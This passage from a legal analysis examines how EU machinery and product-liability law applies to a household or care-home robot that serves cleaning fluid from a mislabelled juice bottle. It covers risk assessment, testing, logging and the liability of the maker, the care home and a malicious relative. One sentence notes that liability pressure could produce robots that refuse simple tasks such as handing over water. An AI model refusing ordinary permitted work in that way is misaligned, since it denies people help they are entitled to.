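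The regulation has no section on SOTIF, but it defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health. That definition doesn't depend on a malfunction, so a robot that misjudges a bottle without malfunctioning can be hazardous.

Certifico's *Regulation on machinery* (2026), a commercial edition of the regulation, lists two amendments up to August 2026. The first concerns emergency procedures, and the second is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which entered into force on 27 July 2026. A third, on digitalisation and common specifications, was still a proposal in June, according to the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026).

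Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. In exchange, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* calls the interval a "two-year limbo", in which makers of AI safety components have no binding rules specific to AI.

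The complaint is fair, but moving machinery out of the AI Act is not the main cause of the interval. Machinery would have had to wait anyway, because the Digital Omnibus also postponed the Act's rules for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) points out that the general safety requirements still apply in the meantime, and that the real level of protection will depend on what the Commission writes.

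A smaller detail of the Digital Omnibus may matter more for effect mismatches. AI used only for convenience doesn't count as a safety component unless its "failure or malfunctioning" would endanger health and safety. A network that recognises drinks seems to be used only for convenience. If it correctly identifies a juice bottle that contains cleaning fluid, it's debatable whether the network has failed.

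### What the maker of the drink-serving robot must do

The Machinery Regulation may not cover a household robot. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's low-voltage or radio-equipment directives, but doesn't define "household appliance". The old directive's exclusion, as quoted in *9th Ordinance to the Product Safety Act* by BAuA, the German occupational-safety institute, mentions only the low-voltage rules. A battery-powered robot with Wi-Fi is therefore more likely to be exempt under the new text, though other product-safety laws would apply. If the maker sells the same robot to care homes in 2027, the exemption for domestic use shouldn't apply.

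The maker must first assess the risks, including those from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Machinery Regulation defines as unintended use that may result from readily predictable human behaviour. People pour cleaning fluid into empty drinks bottles, so the maker should foresee the cleaner's mistake. It is less clear whether the maker must also foresee the malicious relative. Poisoning is rare, but a robot that brings drinks to frail people is an obvious way to do it. A lawyer for the maker could argue that the rule on malicious attempts protects only the control system, which the relative never touched. The regulation doesn't yet apply, so no court has settled the point.

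The protection against corruption would help only if the relative had changed the robot's data, such as its record of which bottle holds what. A more promising rule requires machines that use fluids to be designed to prevent risks from filling and use. Its wording fits a robot that pours drinks, though the drafters may well have been thinking of oil and coolant.

Once the maker has identified the risk, the regulation sets an order of priority for dealing with it:

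1. Remove the hazard through the design, for example by having the robot serve only from sealed cartridges that it can identify.
2. Add protection against what remains, such as a contents sensor or a pause for someone to check the drink.
3. Warn users about any risk that is left.

A line in the manual about decanted liquids is therefore not enough if a safer design is feasible. Under the regulation, if the state of the art makes full protection impossible, the maker must come as close to it as possible. There are few technical standards for this kind of AI so far. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to avoid liability by basing their assessments on current technical standards and taking account of the state of science and technology.

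Testing with ordinary bottles would not be enough, so the maker also has to test bottles with the wrong contents, using harmless substitutes for the dangerous liquids. If a robot makes *n* independent servings without harming anyone, the maker can be 95% confident that the true rate of harm is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 harmless servings. A hundred robots each serving 30 drinks a day would complete them in 100 days. But if none of those bottles had the wrong contents, the trial provides no evidence about what happens when one does.

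The maker must keep the technical documentation, which includes the risk assessment, for at least ten years. The machine must also be able to log interventions and new versions of its safety software, and the log must remain available for five years after each upload. For systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that operate with some autonomy, the maker must make it possible to record the decisions of software-based safety systems, and keep those data for one year. The regulation's definitions don't include "self-evolving", so it's unclear whether this requirement covers a network that stops learning before it goes on sale.

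Such records could show that the robot identified the bottle as juice and didn't check the contents, but not who filled the bottle, unless the robot was watching at the time.

### Who is liable?

The relative who swapped the bottle is the easiest case. In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy proposed three ways to assign criminal responsibility when a machine carries out the physical part of an offence. Under the first, perpetration via another, the machine counts as an innocent agent and the person who used it is guilty. Hallevy applies this mainly to programmers who write software to commit an offence and users who order a machine to commit one. The relative neither programmed the robot nor gave it an order, but the same reasoning applies because the relative intended the offence and arranged for the robot to carry out the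 physical part.

Hallevy's second model covers programmers and users who did not intend an offence but should have foreseen it as a natural and probable consequence of their actions. This could apply to a maker that sold robots it knew confused liquids, provided the country punishes that kind of negligence. In the third model, the machine itself is guilty if it meets every element of the offence, including the mental one. Whether any machine could do so is controversial. Even if one could, a deceived robot would have a defence, since it didn't know about the poison.

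The important law on compensation is the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, which explicitly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured guest must prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the product's ability to keep learning, and any cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety.

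Under the directive, the maker's liability to the injured person isn't reduced when a third party's act, such as a deception, contributed to the damage along with a defect. The maker can try to recover the money from the relative, but the guest doesn't have to wait for that.

So the case against the maker depends largely on whether the robot was defective. A human waiter might also have served from the bottle, since it looked right, but many cleaning fluids smell, and a waiter would have a fair chance of noticing. A maker that sells a robot to do a waiter's job without any way to detect smells has removed a check that people take for granted. That seems a good argument for a defect if the fluid smells strongly and a suitable sensor was affordable. The argument is much weaker for a poison without colour or smell.

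A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the maker refuses. It must also presume one if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The maker can try to rebut either presumption. The logs under the Machinery Regulation are only for showing compliance to the authorities, and the maker may delete the record of safety decisions after a year, although an injured person generally has three years to sue.

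The directive doesn't make the care home liable merely for operating the robot, though a business that substantially modifies a product can take on the maker's responsibilities. National negligence law may still apply if the home's staff stored cleaning fluid in juice bottles or ignored the maker's instructions.

### Liability for effects that nobody listed

A maker can object that these requirements are impossible to meet. If no action model can be complete, even a careful maker will leave out some effects, and an attacker will look for those. Liability can't encourage the maker to add effects it has no way of knowing about. It can only raise the price of robots, keep useful ones off the market, or lead to robots that refuse simple tasks such as handing someone a glass of water. People who would have been safer with a robot then lose out as well.

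A maker can reduce a risk without listing its causes. Suppose 100,000 robots cause five serious injuries a year in ways that nobody predicted, at a cost of €1 million each. An insurer can cover these injuries for €50 per robot per year without knowing what will go wrong. Suppose also that a contents sensor would cost €30 per robot per year and prevent four of the five injuries. The sensor would reduce injury costs by €40 per robot, so a maker that pays for the injuries would save €10 by fitting it, while a maker that doesn't pay for them would save €30 by leaving it out. Anyone injured would have had even less chance than the maker to foresee the problem.

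This works better for accidents than for attacks. If someone published a trick that worked on every robot of the same model, five injuries a year could become five hundred, and the insurer's past figures would be useless. Even so, the maker is usually the only one who can send a correction to all the robots. The directive reflects this by allowing a maker that still controls a product's software to be held liable for failing to supply a safety update.

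The law also limits makers' liability. The product must be defective, and a maker can normally escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under the maker's control. Member states can restrict this defence. The test is what anyone could have discovered, so a missing term in the robot's model is no excuse. For example, people were drinking cleaning fluid from juice bottles long before robots could pour it, so that danger was discoverable.
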